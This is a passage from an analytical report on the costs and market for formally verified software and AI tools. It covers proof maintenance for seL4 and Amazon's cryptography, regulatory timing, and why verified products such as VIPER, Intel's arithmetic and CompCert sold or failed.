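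If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, a developer who still pays the original price for a model chosen t years ago pays gᵗ times as much as a rival who picks the cheapest equivalent today. The rate varies a lot. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available, at 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates for two maths benchmarks, AIME 2024 and MATH 500, that differ by a factor of almost eight.

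| Estimate | Fall per year | Rival's advantage after 6 months | After 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Performance first reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI's average | 13-fold | 3.6-fold | 47-fold |
| MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | 4.9-fold | 121-fold |

A 47-fold advantage sounds fatal, but it applies only to the bill for running the model. If that bill is a share m of the product's total cost, the rival's cost after 18 months is

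> 1 − m + m/47

of what it was. With m at 5%, the rival saves about 5%. With m at 90%, it saves 88%. A dosing tool probably belongs near the low end, because the seller also pays for support, insurance and connecting the tool to hospital records. A translator that works through millions of lines of C may spend most of its budget on the model.

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One reader, Mira, commented that finished work also needs retries, checks and human sign-off, and guessed that their cost falls much more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for part of the fall in prices. The figures also come from general models, so they don't show how quickly a specialised mole classifier improves.

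The greater danger is that the rival spends its savings on a better model. Suppose each year of progress in models makes a tool worth another v pounds a year to the buyer. If the verified tool is always u years behind, and the licence lasts T years, then

> D = v × u × T

The dosing example allowed £500 per licence for lost performance and delay. Suppose half of that covers lost performance, v is £200 and T is five years. The seller still has to recover £2 million.

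| How far behind the verified tool is | Cost of delay per licence | Licences to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | £0 | 471 |
| 3 months | £250 | 500 |
| 18 months | £1,500 | 728 |
| 3 months at first, with no later updates | £2,750 | 1,334 |
| 18 months at first, with no later updates | £4,000 | 8,000 |

In the last two rows the gap keeps growing, and its average over five years is two and a half years more than its starting value. A tool that launches 18 months late but then keeps pace does better than one that launches promptly and never changes. So a buyer should ask both when the first version will be ready and how quickly the seller can release an update with a valid proof.

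AI-written proofs shorten the initial wait. The MIT team verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days. The price of a given level of AI performance would roughly halve in that time at the average rate Epoch AI reports.

### Which changes break which proofs

The amount of work after a change depends on the design of the tool.

| Change | Guard or output checker | Verified network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit to the code | Repair the proofs that depend on the edited part | Usually nothing, unless the edit affects how the program prepares inputs or runs the network |
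| New specification | Prove the new property, often with new invariants | Run the verifier again, and retrain if the network fails |
| Retrained or replaced model | Nothing, if the proof assumes nothing about the model | Verify the new network from the beginning |
| New hardware | Check the assumptions about the processor, sensors and timing | Check that arithmetic and rounding still match the proof |

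The third row matters most for an AI product. Let s be the situation, a the action that the model proposes, and G(s, a) the action that the guard allows. The theorem about the guard is

> for every s and every a, G(s, a) is safe in s

A model M is just a way of choosing a, so substituting M(s) for a gives a proof that G(s, M(s)) is safe. The same proof works unchanged for next year's model, even if that model is a thousand times larger and comes from another company.

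This works only if "every a" means every output the network could produce. The original dosing program, used as a guard, was safe as long as the proposed dose was a number. A developer might have checked that the old network always produced a number and made that an assumption of the proof. If the developer then switches to a network that uses 16-bit numbers to save money, a large intermediate value can overflow to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number". The assumption is now false, even though the guard's code hasn't changed.

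Timing can fail in the same way. The warehouse cart's guard has to run every tenth of a second, and a larger network on the same processor could delay it. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the guard its own processor or use an operating system that guarantees it enough time. Some measurements also have to be repeated for a new model. For example, a new network may propose bolder actions, which could change the share of good actions that the guard wrongly blocks.

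A verified network has no such protection. The score in the earlier mole network, h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, was positive for every x from 2 to 4. Suppose retraining changes the 0.5 to −0.1. The network still labels the measured mole (x = 3) harmless, with a score of 0.9. But at x = 2 the score falls to −0.1, so the label is no longer stable across that range.

Verifying a network again takes mostly computer time. With the limit of 1,000 seconds per image that Melis and colleagues used, 10,000 test images would take at most 116 days on one machine, or a little over a day on 100 machines. A more serious problem is that the developer can't just adopt each month's best model, as an unverified rival can. The new network has to be small enough to verify and specially trained, which again reduces accuracy.

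### What seL4 has cost to keep up to date

The seL4 team has maintained its proof since 2009, longer than almost any other team has maintained a proof of this size. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes how much work several changes took in the early years.

| Change | Effort to write it | Effort to repair the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new request that combines a short sequence of existing ones | 1 day | Less than a week |
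| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The size of a change is a poor guide to the effort needed to repair the proof. One change to the kernel added reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message. The kernel creates and deletes them while it handles messages, but the existing proof relied on careful restrictions on when permissions could be created or deleted. The team had to prove that the old conditions held in many new places, and found that some of them didn't. The repair took 17% of the effort of the original proof.

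In the dosing example, the proof cost £1.6 million, so a change that needed 17% of that would cost £272,000. The example allowed £500 per licence for maintenance, or £250,000 from 500 customers, which doesn't quite cover one such change. If the developer made such a change every year for five years on top of ordinary maintenance, the tool would break even at 840 licences instead of 500.

The proof also saved some work. The team never has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, a task that takes up much of the maintenance budget for ordinary software. In one case, facts from the proof let a programmer shorten an optimisation from about 20 lines of code to one.

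Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, report that the proofs had grown from 200,000 lines to a million and covered three processor architectures. They credit abstraction for some of this. The security proofs, for example, refer to the abstract specification, so most optimisations of the C code don't affect them. But a change that cuts across the abstractions can take a great deal of work. Their example is the kernel's support for mixed-criticality systems, which lets critical and less critical programs share a processor without the less critical ones using up the others' time. The warehouse cart's guard needs this feature.

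According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Proofcraft finished the main correctness proof for this feature in 2026, but only for RISC-V processors, and still had to adapt it to 64-bit Arm. Users could run the feature earlier, but without the proof. A verified product can therefore offer its newest features as soon as its rivals do only if customers accept them unverified.

New hardware has also meant long waits. A security company, HENSOLDT Cyber, paid for the RISC-V proof that the team announced in *RISC-V (RV64) is the third ISA with verified seL4* (2020). Replying to a comment on his microkerneldude blog post *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), Heiser said that work on 64-bit Arm was in progress but not fully funded, and would take "a few person-years" of highly specialist time. Proofcraft completed the last of the security proofs for that architecture in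 2026. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), one difficulty was that some data can stay in the processor's registers when the kernel switches from one program to another, and proving that it doesn't leak required new techniques. A lack of money probably caused much of the five-year wait, so the proof itself probably needed less time.

Customers also have to install security updates despite the proof. Version 17 of the kernel fixed problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported some of these problems. The foundation recommended that everyone upgrade.

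### Proofs that rerun after every edit

Amazon needed proofs that would keep working while the code changed much more often. Many programmers work at once on its s2n library, which implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Amazon and the verification company Galois proved several parts of s2n correct, including HMAC, a method for checking that nobody has altered a message.

For each C function, an engineer describes what the output should be for any input. A tool turns the C code into a logical formula, and an automatic solver checks whether the formula matches the description. If a programmer rewrites the inside of the function, the tool builds a new formula and the solver repeats the check. An engineer has to step in only if the programmer changes the function's inputs or the data that affect its result. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill consider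 this kind of automatic rerun necessary for adoption in production.

Amazon began running the proofs on every proposed change in November 2016. Over the next year or so, the proofs ran 956 times, and engineers had to update them by hand three times. Each time, the engineers finished the update before the code review was done. Many of the 956 runs followed changes to other parts of the library, so the proofs were less robust than you would think from three failures in 956. Still, three repairs a year is very little work compared with the roughly three months it took to write the HMAC proof.

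This convenience made the result somewhat less certain. Each run of the tool covers one message size, and TLS allows messages of up to 16 kilobytes. Checking every size would have taken too long, so the engineers chose six sizes that exercise every branch of the code. With three key sizes and six versions of HMAC, that makes 108 cases, which take about ten minutes in total. The engineers acknowledge that this falls short of a full proof, although it covers far more inputs than tests could. They also assumed that the underlying hash functions were correct.

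Results were similar for a larger Amazon library. Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) reports that about 16 of 616 proposed changes in 2023, or 2.6%, needed repairs to a proof, and that the automatic checks took 30 minutes. But upkeep grows with the amount of verified code. HCSS's *Verification is Engineering* (2020), the summary of a conference talk, reports that going from 200 verified lines of Amazon's C code to nearly 3,000 brought a "huge increase" in the effort needed to change code and maintain proofs.

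Amazon's proofs took less work to maintain than seL4's partly because their specifications hardly change. The official definition of HMAC had changed only once since 2002, and that update didn't affect what the function computes. The specification for a guard that enforces a fixed speed limit is also stable, but one for a hospital's prescribing rules has to change as pharmacists revise those rules in response to new drugs and evidence.

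### Letting AI repair the proof

*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests whether a Lean proof still works after someone rearranges a program without changing its behaviour. Changing a single name repaired many of the broken proofs, so the share of proofs that break is a bad measure of how much work upkeep takes.

Software can make some of these corrections without understanding the proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that tries to fix rejected proof steps. If a step refers to a fact that doesn't exist, the system searches for similar facts and tries those instead. If the step uses the right facts in the wrong way, the system combines them with other common proof commands. The system was designed to write new proofs, but the same method should help when a programmer has renamed something.

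Reply capabilities were a harder change because they made an old invariant false. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a similar case in CertiGC, a verified garbage collector, which finds and reclaims memory that programs no longer need. Its old proof relied on an assumption that failed once programs were allowed to modify existing data. People started the repair, and OpenAI's Codex agent helped finish it. They had to replace the false assumption throughout the proof without weakening the final theorem. The paper describes this as supervised maintenance, with the checker guiding each attempt, and doesn't claim that the agent could have done it alone.

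Agents seem to have made writing the first proof of a kernel 17 times more productive. If they did the same for repairs, the person-year spent on reply capabilities would shrink to about 13 working days. That is a guess from a single comparison, and agents may help less with finding a new invariant than with the rest of the work. But they can also discard a broken proof and write another, which few human teams would have time to do. People would then have to preserve the specification rather than the proof, so the specification should stay locked during repairs too.

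### Products that have to wait anyway

Delay matters less if the rival has to wait too. In the United States, a company usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The company has to test the new version before it applies. On the most common route, called 510(k), the agency then aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions.

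A proof that runs alongside these tests delays the product only by

> max(0, time for the proof − time for the tests)

If the tests take eight months and the proof starts at the same time, a 102-day proof adds no delay and an 18-month proof adds ten months. But if the company wants to include the proof in its FDA application, it must finish the proof before the review begins.

This defence of slow proofs has weakened for AI devices. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve certain changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A company can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, in which it lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For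 instance, the maker of an unverified mole classifier might get permission to retrain it on pictures from new cameras and release each version that passes a stated accuracy test.

A guarded model suits such a plan. The company could promise to put every new model behind the same guard, and the guard's proof would remain valid. The company would still have to test whether the doses below the cap were right for patients, which would probably take longer than rerunning the proof. The maker of a verified network could include verification in its testing procedure, but would probably need to retrain more often to reach both the accuracy and the stability it had promised.

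A proof could in principle shorten regulatory review. If reviewers accept that the guard blocks every dose above 50 milligrams, whatever the model outputs, they have fewer dangers to consider each time the model changes and might authorise a wider range of changes in advance. But the FDA's guidance doesn't offer faster review for a formal proof, and nobody seems to have compared review times for verified and unverified AI devices.

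The closest evidence comes from industrial control. At the foundation's 2026 summit, Philipp Scholl of ABB, which makes protection systems for power grids and railways, described an evaluation of seL4. European law now requires timely security updates over a product's whole life, and an update can force a company to have safety functions certified again. ABB's design uses seL4 to isolate those functions so that engineers can update the other software without disturbing them. Scholl expects this to minimise recertification work. The benefit is plausible and would apply equally to an AI model running beside a certified guard, but the evidence for it is an engineering evaluation, not a record of faster approvals.

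A proof can save time only if it replaces other evidence. June Andronick, who runs both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, found that a draft European security standard for operating systems didn't mention formal verification. Under that draft, for example, the maker of a verified system would still have had to scan its code for memory errors that the proof had ruled out. The drafters have since accepted Andronick's three proposals for adding verification, but they haven't finished the standard. Where rules don't count proofs as evidence, a company has to pay for the proof and still produce the same paperwork as rivals with unverified products.

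## What verified products have sold, and why buyers pay or do not

In the 1980s the US government accepted proofs as evidence, but the products that had them still sold badly. Its Orange Book, issued in 1983, defined classes for rating the security of computer systems. The top class, A1, required a formal proof about a system's design, but not about its code. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that companies completed 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, counting new versions of the same product separately. Only four were at A1, while 60 were at C2 and B1, lower classes that required no proof.

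### Products that were late, slow or incomplete

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, sought an A1 rating for a security kernel it was building for its VAX computers. The kernel was meant to let people with different security clearances share a machine without leaking secrets to each other. Digital began the project in 1981 and had a prototype in 1984, but it didn't start full testing at customers' sites until late 1989.

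The tests went well, but by then the VAX model the kernel ran on was slow and expensive next to newer ones. To save time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting office computers, and potential customers complained. Many customers had also switched from sharing one large machine to using workstations. US export rules, which made such systems hard to sell even to NATO allies, had reduced the market further. Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that sales would never repay the cost of catching up, and Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990.

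Honeywell got an A1 rating for its SCOMP system, but it sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over the class below. On 30 sales that is one or two extra machines, so Honeywell gave up the formal work. Spread over 30 sales, the dosing tool's £2 million would add about £67,000 to each licence.

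Government buyers were partly to blame for the low sales of secure systems. They often demanded strong security when they invited bids, then waived or weakened the requirement. Cheaper and more modern products were available without that level of security. Low sales kept the price of each secure system high, which discouraged more buyers.

Britain had a similar disappointment with VIPER, a simple microprocessor that researchers at the Ministry of Defence designed for uses where a failure could kill people. In 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected to see VIPER in critical equipment delivered from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). By 1991 only one defence project had adopted it. The one civil customer was building a signal control system for Australian railway crossings.

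The ministry's licensees had also started selling the proof before anybody had finished it. MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* that the researchers wanted to link four descriptions of the chip, from a list of what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates. Avra Cohn at Cambridge completed a machine-checked proof of the first link, which took six person-months and more than a million steps. She stopped work on a more detailed proof after seven million steps. The ministry's team had checked the lowest link by simulation and working through cases. Reviewers working for NASA concluded that nobody had formally verified the chip.

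Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to sell VIPER tools, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The company went into liquidation before the case reached court. The Australian customer had also threatened to sue. A magazine article circulated in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) reports that Marconi, which made the prototype chips, had no commercial orders.

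Yet nobody had found a bug in the chip itself. MacKenzie thinks VIPER would have sold poorly even without the dispute. It was too simple and slow for many uses. Engineers were also reluctant to give up familiar processors, whose bugs they knew, for a new chip that needed new software.

### Products that paid off

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong, because some entries were missing from a table in the chip. *Byte* magazine estimated that one in nine billion random divisions would be affected. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate results. After weeks of bad publicity, it offered one to anybody who asked and set aside $475 million to cover the costs.

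At the seL4 team's rate of $140,000 per person-year, that sum would have paid for about 3,400 person-years of proof, or 150 projects the size of seL4. Intel also had an unusually good specification to verify its design against. MacKenzie describes how computer makers argued from 1977 to 1985 over a standard for floating-point arithmetic. The standard they agreed on defined the correct answer to every division. Intel later built up its own verification teams. For the Core i7 processor, launched in 2008, they used formal verification in place of much of the usual simulation testing of the part that carries out instructions.

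The customer for line 14 of the Paris Métro wanted a proof of the safety software before any accident had happened. The line opened in 1998 without drivers, so nobody on board could correct a software error. Matra Transport wrote the software with the B method, in which engineers start from an abstract specification and add detail in steps, proving each step consistent with the one before. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the method, reported in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006) that the software had 86,000 lines of code and needed 27,800 small proofs. A computer found 92% of them, and people did the rest in about seven person-months. Matra skipped the usual tests of individual program units.

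Seven person-months is far less than seL4's 11 person-years, but it excludes the work of writing the specification and its refinements, which came to 115,000 lines. The second product, a driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport, had almost twice as much code, but its manual proofs took under five person-months. Long before AI could help, a company had achieved the kind of saving from reuse that Dalrymple and colleagues predicted.

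The German company AbsInt sells the verified compiler CompCert, which researchers can use for free. One buyer, the engine maker MTU, used it for the controls of emergency generators at nuclear power stations. MTU had to show under a nuclear safety standard that its compiler could be trusted, and it used the proof as part of its case. The proof therefore helped with paperwork MTU had to produce anyway, a benefit most of Digital's customers didn't want. CompCert's modest loss of speed mattered little to MTU, which needed the generators to start reliably.

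Verified cryptography has reached far more people, through free web browsers. Google put Fiat Cryptography's code into Chrome, and Mozilla began putting code from HACL* into Firefox in 2017. Dodds and colleagues report that verified code in Amazon's s2n library protects the traffic of hundreds of millions of people. Hardly any of these users know about the proofs, and none had to choose verified code, because a few engineers at each company decided to replace one small component with another that did the same job.

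| Product | Who bore the loss from a fault | Specification | Who shared the cost | What was late or missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAX kernel | Agencies with secrets to protect | Stable, but for a kind of computing in decline | Nobody, since it never went on sale | Ethernet, and several years |
| VIPER | Operators and the public | Stable | Two known adopters | Speed, functions and part of the proof |
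| Intel's arithmetic | Intel, once it had to replace chips | Fixed by a standard | Buyers of millions of chips | Nothing most buyers would notice |
| Line 14 | The operator and its passengers | Stable rules for train control | One line, then others | Nothing that stopped the line opening |
| CompCert | Makers and users of critical equipment | The C language, which changes slowly | Public research funders, then licensees | Some speed |
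| Browser cryptography | Browser makers and their users | Fixed mathematics | Research funders and browser makers | Nothing most users would notice |

VIPER failed even though it had a stable specification and was meant for systems where a fault could kill, so neither condition separates the successes from the failures. The successful products spread their cost over many more units, or somebody else had paid most of it. Customers also had to change much less to use them. CompCert compiles ordinary C programs, the new browser code computes the same functions as the old, and line 14 was a new railway with no software to replace. VIPER's customers would have had to rewrite their programs.

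The break-even condition therefore needs another term for products that replace something the buyer already has. If X is the cost of switching, the buyer gains when

> A + M ≥ ΔP + Q + D + X

With 1,000 customers, the dosing tool would cost each hospital £3,000, including lost performance and delay, and prevent a loss of £5,000, for a net gain of £2,000. If retraining staff and reconnecting the hospital's records costs more than that, the hospital keeps its old tool. A guard that fits in front of the model the hospital already uses would avoid most of this cost.

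### A free kernel that lost its funding

seL4 has done better than VIPER, but its history shows how hard it is for the people who write a proof to earn money from it. Public money paid for most of the work, and anyone can use the kernel free of charge. In May 2021 CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, disbanded the Trustworthy Systems group that had created it. In iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*, a spokesperson calls formal methods a mature area that now has good support elsewhere. Larry Marshall, then the agency's chief executive, told InnovationAus readers more about the commercial side: he didn't think a spin-out company was feasible in Australia, and the work didn't fit the agency's new focus on AI.

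Heiser, who founded the group, replied in *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (microkerneldude, 2021) that much remained to do. The team hadn't verified seL4 for several processor cores running at once, and it couldn't yet prove that a complete system would meet its deadlines. The US Air Force was funding its work on information leaks through timing, but CSIRO returned the money. Heiser conceded that verified software still cost more to produce than "the usual buggy stuff", though he thought its lifetime cost was probably competitive already.

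The University of New South Wales took the group back and paid for six months' work. *The seL4 Foundation* (Heiser 2022, slides) shows that the group had 38 people in January 2020, 26 a year later and 22 in January 2022, nine of whom were new. Ten former members had moved to other organisations that work on seL4, so some of the expertise survived outside the group.

Several companies now earn money from seL4. Proofcraft, whose founders led the kernel's verification, sells support and new proofs (Brecknell, *Thank you Proofcraft, silver sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2026*). Kry10 offers an operating system built on seL4. In 2025 a US non-profit that promotes trustworthy computing for the defence and intelligence services joined the seL4 Foundation. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, a researcher from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described several years of building products and systems on the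 kernel.

These businesses charge for adapting the kernel and extending its proofs. They don't have to recover the cost of the original work, which was about $3.2 million at the group's own rate. A defence ministry or a carmaker could easily afford that, but each could wait for somebody else to pay. Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4* that researchers have found critical flaws in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial operating systems that also have small kernels. Customers paid for that design, and for support and features, without a proof.

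In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Mike Dodds names CompCert, HACL* and seL4 as evidence that useful verified systems are possible, and points out that research funding paid for all three. Their later sales therefore show that customers will cover the cost of support and upkeep, c in the break-even condition, but not that they would have covered F as well. Intel and Matra are better evidence that customers will cover F, because both companies paid for proofs out of product revenue.

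### Why the market undervalues assurance

Economists have three explanations for weak demand, and each fits only some of these cases.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof described how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The average car on the market then gets worse, the price falls, and in the extreme case only bad cars remain.

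The dosing tool could suffer the same fate. Suppose that several companies advertise "mathematically proven" dosing and that hospitals believe a share q of them. A genuine proof prevents a £5,000 loss, so a hospital expects to save 5,000q. At 1,000 licences the honest product costs the hospital £3,000 more than an ordinary one, so it sells only if

> 5,000q ≥ 3,000

or q is at least 60%. If hospitals trust fewer claims than that, the honest company leaves the market and the remaining claims deserve no trust at all.

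VIPER fits this explanation well, since its customers couldn't judge the proof themselves and some felt deceived when experts judged it. Today a buyer can run a proof checker to learn within hours whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but the buyer still has to understand the theorem. Galois had this difficulty when it verified parts of Amazon's LibCrypto library, and wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats on what the proofs did and didn't cover. Dodds says such caveats tend to disappear as the news passes from engineers to managers to the publicity department, which may announce that the system has no bugs. When somebody finds a bug three months later, the client feels cheated even though the proof is valid.

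Akerlof's argument doesn't explain what happened to Digital. The Orange Book was meant to solve the problem he describes: government experts examined each product and published a rating that any buyer could read. Digital's customers had little reason to doubt the security kernel, but they still preferred workstations. The ratings did lose credibility later. Lipner reports that by the late 1990s, evaluated products resisted attacks no better than others. This is little evidence about proofs, because so few of the products had one, but a buyer who had seen such a rating fail might reasonably ignore the next one.

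Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) explains why companies rush to release unfinished software. Many people choose software because others already use it, and once they have learned it, switching is hard. The first company to enter a market can therefore keep most of it. Anderson says it's rational for such a company to ship now and fix the security by the third version. Extra security can also make work harder for the outside developers whose programs attract customers to a new system.

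This fits Digital very well, since it spent eight years on a product while its customers moved to a different kind of computer. It doesn't fit Intel's arithmetic or line 14, because Intel couldn't repair a faulty chip by releasing a third version, and a railway can't use its first passengers as testers. The maker of a mole classifier on a website can update it every night, and so has a strong reason to ship early. The firmware in an implanted insulin pump is closer to Intel's case.

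The remaining explanation is that b is small because the loss falls on somebody else. Anderson's evidence comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

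Intel's conduct changed in a similar way. While it replaced chips only for customers who could show a need, its users bore most of the loss. When it offered to replace any chip, Intel took on the loss itself. Amazon bears much of the loss if its own encryption fails, because it both writes the code and runs the service. Defence agencies also stood to suffer if their secrets leaked, so on this argument they should have been keen buyers in the 1980s. They weren't, possibly because the officer choosing a computer had a budget and a deadline, while the damage from a leak would fall on other people years later. A hospital's purchasing department may be in the same position.

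### What happens on sales calls

Galois has found paying customers for verified cryptography, the narrow field where proofs have done best. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) describes five years of verifying cryptographic systems for demanding industrial uses. Even so, most of the company's conversations with potential clients end without a project. Galois says this is because most proposals would cost the client more than the benefits are worth.

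The benefit of formal verification often comes only at the end of a project. When a client asks what a certain amount of money would buy in a few months, the answer may be some definitions. If Dodds then suggests a project four times as long for eight times the money, the client usually doesn't call back. By contrast, a few days of testing may find some bugs.

The risk of cancellation makes a late benefit worth even less. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the client's budget or priorities change and the project stops. A proof that pays off only when it is complete then has an expected value, after T months, of

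> 0.95ᵀ × its full value

An 18-month proof keeps 40% of its full value, and one that takes 102 days, as the proof of the MIT team's kernel did, keeps 84%. AI-written proofs therefore help a seller by getting the result to the client before it changes its mind, a benefit that a comparison of labour costs leaves out.

Many developers place almost no value on having fewer bugs, and AI does less to solve this problem. They have already allowed for the cost of bugs or designed their systems to survive them. Dodds found this attitude even among makers of aircraft and ground vehicles. One manufacturer of high-assurance systems believed that its product was already more reliable than its competitors' and that reliability didn't affect its sales.

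The same manufacturer was very interested in compliance. To sell its product, it had to write millions of tests, largely by hand, which exhausted its engineers and delayed its releases. It could easily have justified buying a tool that cut this work. For developers of verified AI tools, M may therefore be a better selling point than A, provided that the rules accept a proof in place of some tests. MTU bought CompCert in such a situation.

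A client with no test suite should usually write one before attempting a proof. Code review, ordinary tests and automatic searches for bad inputs are cheap enough to give more benefit per pound than a proof. Dodds says Galois's LibCrypto work added a final layer of confidence after years of audits by other people. Few products are important enough and well tested enough to justify that. He sees more promise in tools that let an engineer write one specification and use it first for testing and later for proof. Such a tool would also address the objection that proof brings benefits too late, because the tests would find bugs within days.

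A formal methods consultant who writes the newsletter Computer Things sells lighter methods that check a design, and thinks the most likely customers are cloud companies and makers of business software. The companies most worried about correctness want a proof that extends to the running code, which the consultant doesn't provide, so the ideal client is "afraid of bugs, but not TOO afraid". Cheaper AI-written proofs could let small firms serve the more worried companies too.

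### What the surveys can and can't tell a buyer

Surveys of people who use formal methods are much more positive. In *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (2009), Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues collected reports on 62 industrial projects. Respondents said that formal methods had improved quality in 92% of the projects. They reported lower costs in 37% and higher costs in 7%, and for the rest they reported no effect or had no data.

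People who had abandoned formal methods were less likely to answer the survey, so the ratio of about five to one may overstate how often formal methods save money. If formal methods had saved money in half of all projects and wasted it in the other half, and satisfied teams were five times as likely to reply, the ratio would have been the same. The survey shows that some teams saved money, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how likely the next project is to do so.

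*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 130 experts, most of them academics, about obstacles to adopting formal methods. The most common answer, chosen by more than two thirds, was that engineers lack training. Many also blamed academic tools that nobody maintains professionally and formal methods' poor fit with how companies develop products.

Dodds doubts this kind of explanation. He thinks most engineers judge sensibly whether verification is worthwhile for their own systems, and decline it because it isn't. Both views may be right, since untrained staff and badly maintained tools make verification more expensive. But they suggest different remedies. A seller should offer courses if ignorance is the obstacle, whereas if clients have judged correctly, the seller has to make proofs cheaper or solve a problem that clients already want solved.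 AI agents should soon provide a test, because companies don't have to pay to train them. If companies still decline proofs that cost a few hundred euros, lack of training was not the main obstacle.

### AI products sold on formal guarantees

Few AI companies have yet advertised a proof, and those few have tended to promise more than the proof could cover. In 2021 Ghost Locomotion, a member of the seL4 Foundation, was developing self-driving technology for ordinary cars. Daniel Potts of Ghost told the blog microkerneldude that the company was using formal methods to deploy AI "with the guarantee that no harm will be done". A verified kernel such as seL4 can guarantee that a fault in the music player won't corrupt the driving software, but not that the driving software will detect a cyclist. Ghost closed in 2024, so it never tested whether drivers would pay for the smaller guarantee that seL4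 could support.

Amazon sells a more modest product called Automated Reasoning checks, which it released to all customers in 2025. It tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules, such as an airline's refund policy. A language model translates the rules into logic, the customer reviews the translation, and a solver determines whether each answer is consistent with the rules. Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". The figure is below 100% because the system can still mistranslate a customer's question or the chatbot's answer into logic, and the solver's proof does not cover that step.

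Amazon's check is easy to buy because it shares the features of the earlier successes. It works with a model the customer already has, Amazon spreads the cost over many customers, and each company can start with one short policy. Customers also supply the rules, which avoids a difficult specification. But an answer that passes isn't proved correct by the standard used for a checked-output tool, because the trusted part includes a language model.

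### Will AI-found flaws create demand?

AI now finds software flaws quickly and cheaply, which could give buyers a new reason to want proofs. The effect depends on how many flaws an organisation can repair. Let f be the number of new flaws that come to light each month in the software it uses, and r the number it can patch. If f is greater than r, the backlog after t months is

> (f − r) × t

A verified component can become much more valuable once an organisation falls behind on patching. Suppose a hospital can test and install 20 patches a month. It keeps up when 15 flaws are found each month. If AI doubles that to 30, the hospital has 120 unpatched flaws after a year, and attackers can use the same AI to find them. If one component accounts for a third of the flaws, replacing it with a verified version that has none would reduce the monthly number from 30 to 20, and the backlog would stop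 growing. At the old rate, the hospital was already keeping up, so the same replacement would only have saved it five patches a month.

However, most of this new demand may go to a cheaper remedy. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of the serious security flaws in some of their largest products to mistakes in handling memory. Rewriting a program in Rust prevents most such mistakes without requiring a proof of what the program does, and AI can do much of the rewriting. AI can also write patches, though the hospital still has to test and install them. Each flaw a vendor fixes makes its unverified product a little better. If the product changes slowly, AI may eventually run out of flaws it can find, and E will fall.

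A proof also protects only the part it covers, as the recent flaws outside seL4's proofs showed. A customer who buys a verified component to avoid monthly patches may still have to patch it, though less often.

The activity around seL4 in 2026 suggests that governments and specialist companies are more interested in it than they were in 2021. It isn't good evidence of rising sales, because sellers of verified software rarely publish prices or customer numbers. The National Cyber Security Centre's projects, for example, may show only that a government agency with its own experts can use seL4, as defence agencies already could.

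Insurance premiums could give clearer evidence, since a discount for formally verified software would put a price on the loss that a proof prevents. No insurer seems to have published such a discount, and insurers have good reason to wait because they have little data. Suppose 2% of customers with ordinary tools make a claim each year and a verified tool halves that to 1%. An insurer would have to follow about 2,300 customers with each kind of tool for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With fewer than 30 sales, Honeywell's system would have taken more than 75 years to produce that much data. A verified component in a browser or cloud service reaches enough users within days, but those users don't buy separate insurance for it.

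## Changing the balance with procurement rules, subsidies and liability

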